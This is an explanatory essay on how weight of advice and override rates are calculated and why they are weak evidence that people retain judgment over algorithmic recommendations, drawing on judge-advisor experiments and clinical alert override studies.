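# Weight of Advice and Override Rates as Evidence of Retained Human Judgment

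## How people's use of machine advice is measured

Computer systems now recommend decisions in many kinds of work, but a person usually makes the final choice. For example, a program may advise a doctor to order a test or a benefits officer to refuse a claim. Two measures describe how people treat such advice. The weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that people reject. The first measure comes from psychology experiments, many of which studied advice from other people, and the second comes from workplace software records.

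People often treat weight of advice and override rates as evidence that a person retains judgment, meaning that the person's own assessment of the case makes a difference to the final decision. They reason that someone who moves only part of the way toward the advice, or rejects some of it, is presumably still deciding. How well either number supports that claim depends a good deal on the setting it comes from. The most important difference between the laboratory and the workplace is whether anyone records what the person thought before the advice arrived.

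### Estimate, advice, estimate

Experimenters use a setup called a judge-advisor system, which later researchers usually trace to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The judge makes the final decision, and the advisor, a person or a machine, only offers a recommendation. Earlier research on decisions had paid rather little attention to advice. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, quotes Sniezek and Buckley's call for studies that "represent the social aspect of many important decision making situations".

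Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, describe the usual procedure. The judge estimates an unknown quantity, sees an estimate from another person, a group or an algorithm, and then gives a second estimate, which may repeat the first, copy the advice or fall somewhere else. They give as a typical example an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000). Undergraduates dated 15 historical events, such as the first discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls, saw someone else's estimate for each, and answered again. They earned 12 shekels for taking part and one more for each estimate that was more accurate than average. They could not choose whether to see the advice, and they could not question the person who had given it.

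Some experiments ask people to choose between options instead of estimating a quantity. Researchers then cannot measure how far an answer moves toward the advice, so they count how often people switch from their first answer to the advisor's.

Researchers changed little in this procedure when they replaced the human advisor with a machine. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes a literature that already treats algorithms and chatbots as advisors. In a 2022 experiment that Løhre and Halkjelsvik recount, family doctors read realistic descriptions of hypothetical patients whose symptoms might suggest cancer, estimated the probability of cancer, saw a validated risk algorithm's estimate, and then revised their own. This task was much closer to the doctors' work than a history quiz. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating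 Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, date the surge of such studies with AI advisors to around 2020. Most of these studies used models that output a single label.

The procedure is useful because the first estimate records where the judge stood without the advice, which gives the experimenter a starting point for measuring any later movement. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants made a yes-or-no decision, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received the model's advice only if it contradicted their decision. The researchers had first tried the task on ten students and found that advice matching a student's first decision never led the student to change it. That trial was very small, but showing only contradictory advice still seems right for the purpose, because when the advice repeats the judge's first answer, the final answer reveals almost nothing about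 the advice's influence.

The procedure also requires participants to give an answer before they see the advice, which a workplace may not. Yonah and Kessler (2021), in *They don't Know Better than I do*, point out that a judge who always sees the problem first has no opportunity to hand over the decision without looking at it. The requirement in effect ensures some assessment of the case, although a lazy participant can type in any number. Such an experiment can show how far people shift once they hold a view, but not whether they would have formed one if they didn't have to. For a busy official with a screen full of recommendations, that may be the main question.

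Laboratory experiments also leave out much of the context of real decisions. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and found that 81.8% used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, an anonymous participant decides alone within minutes, with a small payment at stake and no past or future relationship with the advisor. Research inside organisations looks at managers and chief executives, whose decisions can take months, but it usually asks them afterwards how much advice they sought, so it doesn't record their answers before and after receiving it. Outside the laboratory, researchers find such pairs of answers mostly by chance. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found them in a Norwegian television game show, where contestants give a numerical estimate, can ask family, celebrities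 or their home town for another, and can then change their answer.

### Accept or override

In a workplace, professionals normally see the recommendation together with the case. If their final decision differs from the recommendation, it counts as an override. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations people saw, and the agreement rate is one minus the override rate.

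HL7, a standards organisation for health data, publishes a specification for software that shows clinicians advice while they work in a patient's record. Each piece of advice appears as a "card". If the clinician accepts a suggestion, the record system can send back the card's identifier, the outcome "accepted" and the time. If she dismisses the card, the outcome is "overridden", and she can add an optional reason. The outcome field is mandatory in the feedback message and allows only those two values. No standard field records what the clinician had in mind before the card appeared.

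The record system also sends no feedback when a clinician does not touch a card, partly because she may still act on it later. A hospital that calculated its override rate from this feedback alone would therefore leave out every card that was displayed but left untouched. The rate can change a lot depending on whether untouched cards count as overrides, as agreements or not at all, and someone reading the final percentage may not know which convention was used.

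PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes a prototype assistant for the agents who handle a backlog of pay cases at Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), a federal department. The assistant gathers the account data, compares them with pay rules and collective agreements, and points out discrepancies, such as a salary on file that does not match the agreed rate for the grade. Agents can go through the steps behind the recommendation, correct errors and amend the result. The department says that agents make their own assessment and decide every case, which may well be true. But in the process PSPC describes, the assistant produces its recommendation before the agent's review begins. Unless agents write down their own answer before seeing the recommendation, their acceptance of it does not show what they would have concluded without it.

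The workplace rate therefore includes the cases that *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* left out as uninformative, those in which a professional would have reached the machine's answer unaided. Each one adds an agreement to the log. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same criticism of experiments that only count accepted and rejected outputs, because the count does not separate people who relied on the AI from people whose own judgment happened to match it.

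Weight of advice and override rates both require advice that contains a definite answer, which a person can move toward or reject. Much advice doesn't contain one. Chang lists neutral information, help with how to decide, and moral support alongside recommendations for and against an option. Conversations with chatbots fit these measures even less well. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model may argue for both options or recommend neither, and that its influence can build up over many turns through framing and wording, with no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects anything. The two measures can still be applied to systems that output a score, a label or a proposed action, which remain the ordinary case in clinics and public offices.

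### Control is not accuracy

A person controls a decision when their assessment affects the outcome, whether or not that outcome is right. Control and accuracy are easily confused. For example, four reviewers in a benefits office might each have one claim and one recommendation from the same system.

| | The outcome is right | The outcome is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful reviewer** | Reads the file, finds that the claimant's income is over the limit, and accepts the recommendation to refuse | Reads the file, misunderstands the rule on irregular earnings, and overrides a recommendation that was correct |
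| **Inattentive reviewer** | Accepts without opening the file, and the recommendation is correct | Accepts without opening the file, and the recommendation is wrong |

Only the two careful reviewers control their decisions, even though one of them gets it wrong and one of the two inattentive reviewers sends the claimant the right letter.

The careful reviewer who accepts the system's refusal still has control in this sense, even though the outcome is the same as it would have been without her. If she had found the income to be below the limit, she would have overridden the refusal. Nothing in the file could have led her inattentive colleague to do so, because he never opened it. Control in this sense depends partly on what would have happened in a case that did not occur, which is a large part of why it is hard to infer from a record of what did happen.

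Checking outcomes does not solve this problem, because someone who accepts every recommendation is right exactly as often as the machine. If the system is correct in 95 cases out of 100, so is that person, who then scores higher in an audit of results than a careful colleague who is correct in 90. The more accurate the system is, the higher a person who accepts its advice without reading it will score.

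In Yonah and Kessler's first experiment, people who relied on advice without assessing the case themselves were more accurate than those who assessed it, though the advice came from a crowd rather than a machine. The 106 participants had to say whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. After ten practice rounds, they played a round with a bonus for the correct answer, in which they could either watch the dots or see answers attributed to 20 other viewers, but not both. Seventy people watched the dots, and 78.6% of them answered correctly. Of the 36 who chose the crowd's answers, 94.4% were correct. Those 36 were arguably not inattentive, since they had made a sensible judgment about the source. But they had no view of their own about these particular dots that could have affected their answers.

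Accuracy can help in assessing human control, mainly because catching a wrong recommendation is some sign that a person looked at it. But it fails as a general measure of control, so an organisation that wants to show that its staff really make the decisions needs other evidence.

### Why organisations use these numbers

Organisations have reasons to want such evidence. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment. In one hiring process, a manager may consider a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected on a low automated score and a manager contributes only a click. A person takes part in both decisions, but to very different degrees. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the concept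 of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An employer that has to show how much its managers contribute to decisions will naturally look at what it can count.

The regulator has pointed toward the agreement rate as a measure. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO advised that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement is much easier to monitor than genuine assessment, which requires more than a count.

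An override rate can also take less work to measure than the weight of advice. Canadian federal departments must complete a risk questionnaire for automated decision systems, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (updated in May 2026) covers audit trails and tells departments to have information ready about the record of the system's recommendations or decisions, along with any log. If such a log also holds the final decisions, an analyst can calculate the override rate with one division and without interrupting staff. The weight of advice also requires a first estimate, but collecting it only means asking people to enter a number twice.

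Both numbers are also attractive because they record behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues follow a definition of overreliance as something people do, not a feeling or an attitude. Asking reviewers whether they felt in charge of their decisions would record a feeling instead, and people can be sincerely mistaken about how much advice has influenced them.

*Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) tested whether people are more confident in advice when they see it before making their own estimate. In the first of its three experiments, 120 students worked with the dates of 100 historical events. Some estimated each date and then saw another student's estimate, while others saw the other student's estimate first and then gave their own. Both groups then judged how likely it was that the other student's estimate was close to the truth. They had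 the same information by then, so their confidence should have been equal if the advice had merely informed them. Across the experiments, the people who saw the advice first were more confident in it. Koehler and Beauregard argue that the advice had pulled what these people took to be their own independent estimates toward it, seemingly without their awareness, and that they then mistook the closeness of the two for confirmation.

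The participants were students guessing dates with help from other students, and a radiologist who has read scans for twenty years may be less easily swayed. But the result is a good reason to be wary when a reviewer says "I would have decided that anyway". She may be right, or she may have formed that view only after seeing the recommendation. A record of her behaviour avoids this problem because it does not depend on her memory or self-insight.

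An accept-or-override log shows how often a person's decisions agree with an algorithm's recommendations, but not what she would have decided without them or how likely she was to follow them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) separates these quantities in a model of courtroom judges who receive an algorithmic score. The model gives each judge a default decision, which she would make without the score, and a separate probability of following the algorithm's recommendation. Because the default sometimes coincides with the recommendation, a judge can agree with the algorithm without following it, so her rate of agreement is at least as high as her rate of following.

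When a professional accepts a recommendation, the record looks the same whether they assessed the case and reached the same answer (concurrence) or adopted the advice without assessing either the case or the source (surrendered judgment).

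## Weight of advice: calculation, findings and limits

Experimenters who use the estimate-advice-estimate procedure can get round part of this problem, because they know what the judge thought before the advice arrived. They calculate the weight of advice with this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which a judge's initial estimate is 150, the advice is 163 and her final estimate is 155. These could be guesses at a man's weight in pounds from a photograph, a task that some of the best-known experiments use. The judge moved 5 of the 13 pounds towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38. It would be 0 if she had kept her initial estimate and 1 if she had switched to 163.

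Rearranged, the same formula makes the final estimate a weighted average of the other two: 0.38 × 163 + 0.62 × 150 ≈ 155. But this is only arithmetic, and it works for any final estimate between the two numbers, including one the judge reached by looking at the photograph again and forgetting about the advice.

### Where the ratio breaks down

When the advice equals the initial estimate, the weight of advice is undefined because the formula divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compared patients with schizophrenia with a control group, left out 2.33% of answers for this reason. Exact matches are rare when people estimate quantities, so the loss is usually small. But the omitted answers are those in which judge and advisor independently reached the same number, so the measure describes only how people respond to advice that differs from their own estimate.

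Scores can also become extreme when the first guess is close to the advice. A judge who first guesses 162 and sees advice of 163 scores −2 if she settles on 160 and 3 if she settles on 165. A few scores like these can distort a group's average, so researchers often set a minimum distance between the first guess and the advice. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, asked people which way a cloud of dots was moving and excluded trials in which the judge's answer and the advisor's were less than 5 degrees apart. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, excluded forecasts that started less than five units from the advice.

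At larger distances, scores can also fall below 0, when the judge moves away from the advice, or rise above 1, when she moves past it. Many researchers truncate these scores, counting everything below 0 as 0 and everything above 1 as 1. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out that the average is then always positive. Suppose that half of a group moves toward the advice with a weight of 0.4 and the other half, who distrust the source, move away from it with a weight of −0.4. The group's average is 0, but truncation raises it to 0.2.

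Bailey and colleagues think this is rarely a serious problem, since most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri's data support this view. When Liu and Sinchaisri recalculated their averages with four different minimum distances, with and without truncation, no average changed by more than 0.03. The problem could be worse in a workplace where staff resent the system.

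### Influence that leaves the number alone

People can use advice without changing their estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found in six experiments that the closer advice was to participants' first estimates, the more it raised their confidence in their final ones. This could happen even when they gave the advice no weight. A doctor who puts a patient's risk of cancer at 4%, sees an algorithm's estimate of 4.5% and stays at 4% has a weight of advice of 0. If the algorithm's estimate makes her confident enough to cancel a second opinion, it has still affected the patient's care.

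Advice on one case can also change a judge's own estimates in later cases. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate air distances between European capitals. In the first of three experiments, everyone practised on ten distances without advice. For the next 20, some saw estimates from one earlier participant, some saw a different person's estimate each time, and some saw none. Over the three experiments, students' first estimates, made before they saw advice on that pair of cities, improved after they had received advice on other distances, particularly when the advice was good.

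The weight of advice is calculated separately for each case, so it counts any improvement the judge has gained from using the system as the judge's own. After a year with a good system, an official's first estimate may be heavily influenced by it. Her estimate may also be so close to the system's that she sees no reason to change it, which would give her a weight near 0. Whether she has lost any control is debatable, since people also learn from colleagues and textbooks. But her first estimate no longer shows what she would have thought without the system.

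The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the judge's own estimate. Yaniv found in 2004 that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own view, but he sorted the advice into three broad groups (near, intermediate and far). Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt treated distance as a continuous quantity and found a curve, with low weights for both very near and very far advice. People were much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was near, perhaps because they regarded the two as practically the same. The distance they moved kept rising as the advice got further away, even where the weight, which is the share of the gap they moved, fell. For example, a judge might move 0 units when the advice is 2 away, 15 when it is 30 away and 30 when it is 100 away. Her weights would be 0, 0.5 and 0.3, although she moved further each time.

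This makes it risky to compare weights between settings. If one hospital's algorithm usually gives estimates close to the doctors' own, and another's usually gives estimates moderately far from them, the first hospital will probably report a lower weight of advice even if its doctors are no more independent.

### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

An average weight of 0.5 can come from ten judges who each move halfway toward the machine's advice, or from five who ignore it and five who copy it. In the second case, nobody combined the advice with their own estimate. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Soll and Larrick warned in 2009 that a reported mean can give the false impression that people are blending the two numbers. When researchers plot individual scores, they typically find three clusters: one at exactly 0, one at exactly 1 and one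 spread out between them.

Himmelstein and Budescu use a model that treats these as separate kinds of response. The judge first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, each with some probability. Only if she compromises does she go on to choose a weight between 0 and 1, which the model draws from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves over that range). If *d* is the probability of declining, *a* the probability of adopting and *m* the average weight among those who compromise, then:

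average weight of advice = *a* + (1 − *d* − *a*) × *m*

Different groups can have the same average weight of advice. If 40% of judges decline the advice, 10% adopt it and the remaining 50% move halfway towards it, the average is 0.35. If 60% decline, 30% adopt and 10% move halfway, the average is also 0.35, but three times as many people have replaced their own number with the machine's.

Himmelstein and Budescu also used the model to reanalyse the 2015 experiments on distance. They traced the low weight of advice close to a judge's own estimate to judges who declined it outright. The general tendency to favour one's own estimate came from judges who compromised but gave their own number more weight when they averaged.

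The frequency of each response varies a good deal. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people adopted advice outright fairly rarely, but in some studies they declined advice more often than they compromised.

The three clusters (declining, adopting and averaging) describe behaviour better than the mean does, but they do not show how much anyone thought. Himmelstein and Budescu describe declining or adopting advice as low-effort and averaging as high-effort, which seems to suggest that adopters have given up their judgment. But some people may adopt a number outright because they have thought hard about who is more likely to be right, and others may split the difference out of habit.

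### How much weight the advice deserves

A judge who wants to be accurate should sometimes give the advice a very high weight. To see how high, suppose that her estimates and the advisor's are both unbiased, so that each one's errors average out to zero, and that their errors are independent of each other. Let *J* be the variance of the judge's errors and *A* the variance of the advisor's. If she gives the advice a weight of *w*, the variance of the error in her final estimate is:

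(1 − *w*)² × *J* + *w*² × *A*

This is smallest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero:

−2(1 − *w*) × *J* + 2*w* × *A* = 0

Solving for *w* gives:

*w* = *J* / (*J* + *A*)

The best weight is thus the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. When judge and advisor are equally good, it is 0.5, which is why researchers usually take an even split as the right response to advice from a fellow participant. If the machine's variance is a quarter of the judge's, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Setting the judge's own variance at 1, the results for different weights are:

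| Weight given to the machine | Error variance of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 1.00 |
| 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 1 (copies it) | 0.25 |

With a machine this accurate, copying its estimate is better than averaging it with the judge's own. The best weight is 0.8 rather than 1 because the judge's estimate still adds information, but this assumes that her errors are independent of the machine's. If both work from the same incomplete file, they will tend to make the same mistakes. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors is enough to raise the best weight to 1.

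A high weight does not prove that someone has stopped judging. An official might study a system's record, conclude that it is much more reliable than she is, and give its advice a weight of 0.8. Following a source because of a considered view of it is called deference. But a colleague who copies the system in eight cases out of ten without reading the file, and ignores it in the other two, also averages 0.8.

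People rarely give advice the best weight, even when they have the information they need to do so. Zonca and colleagues gave 89 participants seven artificial advisors that differed in accuracy, in average confidence and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. They used a statistical model to calculate the best possible final answer on each trial from everything the participant could have known at that moment. Participants adjusted to the different advisors but gave too much weight to their own answers and confidence. The bias remained in the second experiment, where participants were told their own and the advisor's accuracy and confidence. It did the most harm when the advisor was good.

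### Why people favour their own estimates

Psychologists call this tendency egocentric discounting. For years they quoted a typical weight of around 0.3. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, and estimated the weight at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Their tests suggested that studies with low weights were less likely to be published, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. They searched the literature in 2020, before chatbots were widely used.

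Most characteristics of the judges, including age, gender and how individualistic their country was, made no difference in this analysis. The description of the advisor mattered more. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the advisor sounded expert. With a neutral description, they moved much further on uncertain or subjective questions (55%) than on questions with a definite answer (35%). An employer could therefore change the weight of advice by editing a line of text about the system, without changing the staff, cases or recommendations.

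Researchers have proposed several explanations for discounting, and more than one may be right. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two. One is that judges know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. The other is anchoring, in which people stay too close to their first estimate and so think less about the advice.

Low weights can also be sensible. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, studied pairs of people who made their first estimate together. They proposed that pairs move less because they understand that an outside opinion adds less to a judgment two people have already made. This is consistent with the formula. If all three people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the pair's average has half the variance of a single estimate, and the best weight for the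 advisor drops from a half to a third. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues more broadly that people in these experiments would earn more by listening more, but they bring habits from a world in which trusting too easily can end very badly.

### Algorithms as advisors

Researchers long expected people to discount advice from algorithms more than advice from other people, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. This expectation came largely from experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster who performed worse.

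In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the weight of advice to test whether people respond differently to advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm. They gave everyone in an experiment the same numerical advice, but told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, calculated by a very simple algorithm.

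| Task | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Advice labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart position of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Whether one stranger would find another attractive | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight of a person in a photograph (repeated with students) | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People gave the algorithm more weight every time, even when predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give advice 14 percentage points more weight when it was labeled as human, but participants gave it about 11 points more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

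In their reanalysis, Himmelstein and Budescu found that the higher averages came from people who adopted the algorithm's number outright. People who compromised did not move noticeably closer to it. The label led more people to replace their own estimate, which matters more for the question of control than a general shift of a few pounds would.

Even so, people gave the algorithm much less weight than it deserved. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 participants how the advice had been produced. Some received the estimate of one person picked at random from 314, for which the ideal weight is 0.5. They gave it a weight of 0.24, which was 0.26 too low. Others received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314, for which the ideal weight is practically 1. They gave it 0.34, which was 0.66 too low. People can thus prefer an algorithm to a human advisor and still seriously underuse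 it.

Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 professionals who worked on national security for the US government and compared them with 301 people from an online labour marketplace. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the chances of three events, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the online group. They gave less weight to all advice, whether it came from people or from an algorithm. Their forecasts after receiving the algorithm's advice were less accurate than the online group's.

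The national security professionals clearly kept to their own views, but a general reluctance to take advice would explain this as well as retained judgment would. They may have had good reasons to trust their own knowledge of world affairs. However, their experience is of no obvious use in guessing a stranger's weight, which was one of the tasks.

More recent work has mostly supported Logg and colleagues against the older view. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, presented at a conference in 2026, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues had planned to test whether combining human and algorithmic advice would cure algorithm aversion. In two preregistered studies, they showed participants that the algorithm was good but imperfect, which should produce aversion, but they found none. Participants discounted the same advice less when they believed that an algorithm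 had at least partly produced it.

Greater use of advice is not always an improvement. In *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, Daschner and Obermaier ran two online experiments with business forecasts. Participants who saw how good earlier advice had been compared with their own forecasts used later advice more, including advice that was relatively bad. Showing a range of likely values instead of a single number seemed to help, though less so when the range was uninformative. An employer who saw only that the weight of advice rose after such feedback might conclude that staff had learned when to trust the system, even though they were also using more of its relatively bad advice.

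People's ratings of their advisors are an even weaker guide to how much they follow the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, while a third group received no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and also as more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

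### Two weights from the same forecasts

Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting study shows how much the result can depend on the calculation. In their online game, 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, then saw one or two recommendations and forecast again. The screen attributed each recommendation to the city's own AI system (called enterprise AI), a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had written all the numbers in advance.

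They calculated each source's influence in two ways. The first was the usual weight of advice, averaged for each participant and then across participants. The second was a pooled fit, which finds the single weight that best predicts all the final forecasts together.

| Source of the advice | Pooled fit | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
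| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The gap arises because the pooled fit counts each round in proportion to the square of the distance between the first forecast and the advice. Suppose a participant moves 2 units toward advice that is 10 away, and later moves 60 units toward advice that is 100 away. Her two weights are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. In the pooled fit, the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first, so the result is almost 0.6. The higher pooled figures therefore suggest that participants moved a larger share of the distance when the advice was further away, which fits the earlier finding that people tend to ignore advice close to their own view.

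The order of the sources also reverses, with enterprise AI having the most influence by the pooled fit and the least by the average. The uncertainty is too large for either order to mean much, and each source came with different forecasting tasks, so the study cannot show which one people preferred. But the choice of method matters for anyone using such a number as evidence. A company could correctly calculate that its staff give personal AI a weight of 0.41 and conclude that they mostly rely on themselves, while a critic could correctly calculate 0.55 from the same forecasts and conclude the opposite.

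### From a low weight to retained judgment

To conclude from an average weight of 0.3 that a group has kept control of its decisions, one must assume that the judges based their first estimates on the cases and held back from the advice because of what they found there. One must also assume that the average fairly describes the individual decisions and that the judges' final estimates differ enough from the advice to affect the outcome.

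A participant who types 150 for every photograph and then moves a third of the way toward the advice has a weight of advice of 0.33, close to the usual average, without having looked at a single face. Anchoring would produce this result because it keeps people close to their first number whether or not they had a reason for it. An analyst can partly check for this by testing whether the first estimates vary with the facts of the cases, but the weight of advice does not include that check.

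A stubborn judge, who ignores all advice and so has a weight of 0, is a harder case. If she studied the file carefully before the advice arrived, she does control the decision. But she would also have scored 0 if the advice had relied on a page she had missed, so her score is no evidence that she considered the advice. The score may also be a poor predictor of what she would do at work, because asking people for a first estimate may change how they treat the advice.

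The average weight of advice doesn't describe individual decisions when people sometimes adopt the advice outright. If a benefits office copies the system's figure in 30% of its decisions and ignores it in the other 70%, the average weight is 0.3. The office as a whole seems independent, but claimants in the 30% get the system's figure unaltered. The office would learn more by counting the decisions with a weight of exactly 1 and then looking at those files.

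Finally, a judge can stay closer to their first estimate than to the advice and still have no effect on the outcome. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose estimated risk of cancer is above 3%. A doctor first estimates a patient's risk at 2%, sees the algorithm's estimate of 10% and settles on 5%. Her weight of advice is only 0.375, but the patient now gets a referral. If she always gives the algorithm that weight, then whenever its estimate is 10%, her final estimate will be at least 3.75%, even if her first was zero, and the patient will be referred whatever she sees in them.

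An advisor can also allow for a low weight in advance. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model, an advisor who knows the judge's starting view and how much weight she gives to advice can exaggerate the recommendation just enough to bring her to a chosen target. The judge who guessed 150 moved 5/13 of the way toward the advice, so to bring her to 163, the advisor would have to recommend about 184. People may give somewhat less weight to advice so far from their own view, so the advisor might need to exaggerate further. But if her weight stayed the same, the judge would still score only 0.38 and would finish on the number the advisor had chosen.

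## High override rates: clinical alerts and adjusted forecasts

Calculating the weight of advice requires the estimate a person made before seeing the advice. Workplace records usually lack this estimate, so organisations count overrides instead. These counts are often very high in hospitals, and in some, doctors reject more than nine in ten of the warnings their prescribing software shows. How strongly such rates indicate independent judgment depends on what the hospital counted and why the doctors rejected the warnings.

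### What goes into the count

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) studied alerts that interrupt staff's work at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. It counted an alert as overridden if staff did not accept or acknowledge it.

The same clicks can produce very different override rates, depending on how they are counted. Suppose one doctor dismisses an alert about a patient 19 times and accepts it the 20th. A second doctor sees one alert for each of four patients, overrides one and accepts the other three. The override rate is 83% (20 of 24) if every alert is counted, but 20% (one of five) if only the final response for each patient is counted.

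| Way of counting | Override rate |
|---|---|
| All alerts | 20 of 24, or 83% |
| Patients whose last alert ended in an override | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Average of the two doctors' own rates | (95% + 25%) / 2, or 60% |

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a real alert of this kind at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert prompted doctors to review whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, and if a doctor dismissed it, it reappeared the next time they opened the patient's record. It appeared 66,049 times for 1,874 patients, and doctors dismissed it 91.2% of the time. But they also acted on it 5,813 times, or about three times per patient. Those responses may have been spread unevenly, but it is possible that doctors eventually acted on the alert for nearly every patient, which would put the override rate per patient close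 to zero.

Many systems also let people postpone an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert that recommended a drug and a blood test to primary care doctors whose patients had chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors had to accept it, give a reason for overriding it, or ask for a reminder at the next visit. Of 1,243 alerts, they overrode 742 (59.6%) and deferred 182. The override rate is 74.3% if deferrals count as overrides and 69.9% if deferred alerts are excluded.

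Doctors can also change their minds after the alert closes. In the trial that Samal and colleagues analysed, doctors who saw the alert ordered what it recommended more often than doctors who did not (49.9% against 34.6%), although they often didn't place the order through the alert. So some of the recorded overrides may have ended with the doctor ordering what the alert recommended.

By contrast, the software log in a Seoul emergency department undercounted overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) sampled 382 drug alerts, of which the log classed 200 as overridden and 182 as not overridden. Patients' records showed that many doctors had cancelled a prescription after an alert and then ordered it again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, which raised the total from 200 to 355, or from 52%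 of the sample to 93%. The log had therefore misclassified most of the apparent agreements in the sample. Neither percentage is the department's overall override rate, because the researchers chose similar numbers from each group and picked alerts that doctors often overrode.

### Old and new rates

Articles on drug alerts often say that clinicians override 49% to 96% of them. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), which reviewed 17 papers published up to the end of 2004. Only nine of those papers gave override rates, and four of the nine came from Boston. The range also leaves out warnings of serious overdoses, which doctors overrode only about a quarter of the time. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) still repeats the range, although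 the range describes software that is now more than twenty years old.

Recent rates vary at least as much. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they saw in 2023. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate at Sanford Health, another American health system. Doctors there overrode 882 (37%) of the 2,361 alerts warning them that a patient's genes could slow the breakdown of certain painkillers, such as ibuprofen.

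That average covers wide differences between specialties. Doctors overrode 4% of the alerts in emergency departments, 52% in family and internal medicine and 57% in rheumatology. The patient's history mattered even more. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had already had a prescription for one of these painkillers and about 4% when the patient had not. Rheumatologists presumably treat many people who have taken such drugs for years, so their higher rate does not show that they are more independent than emergency doctors.

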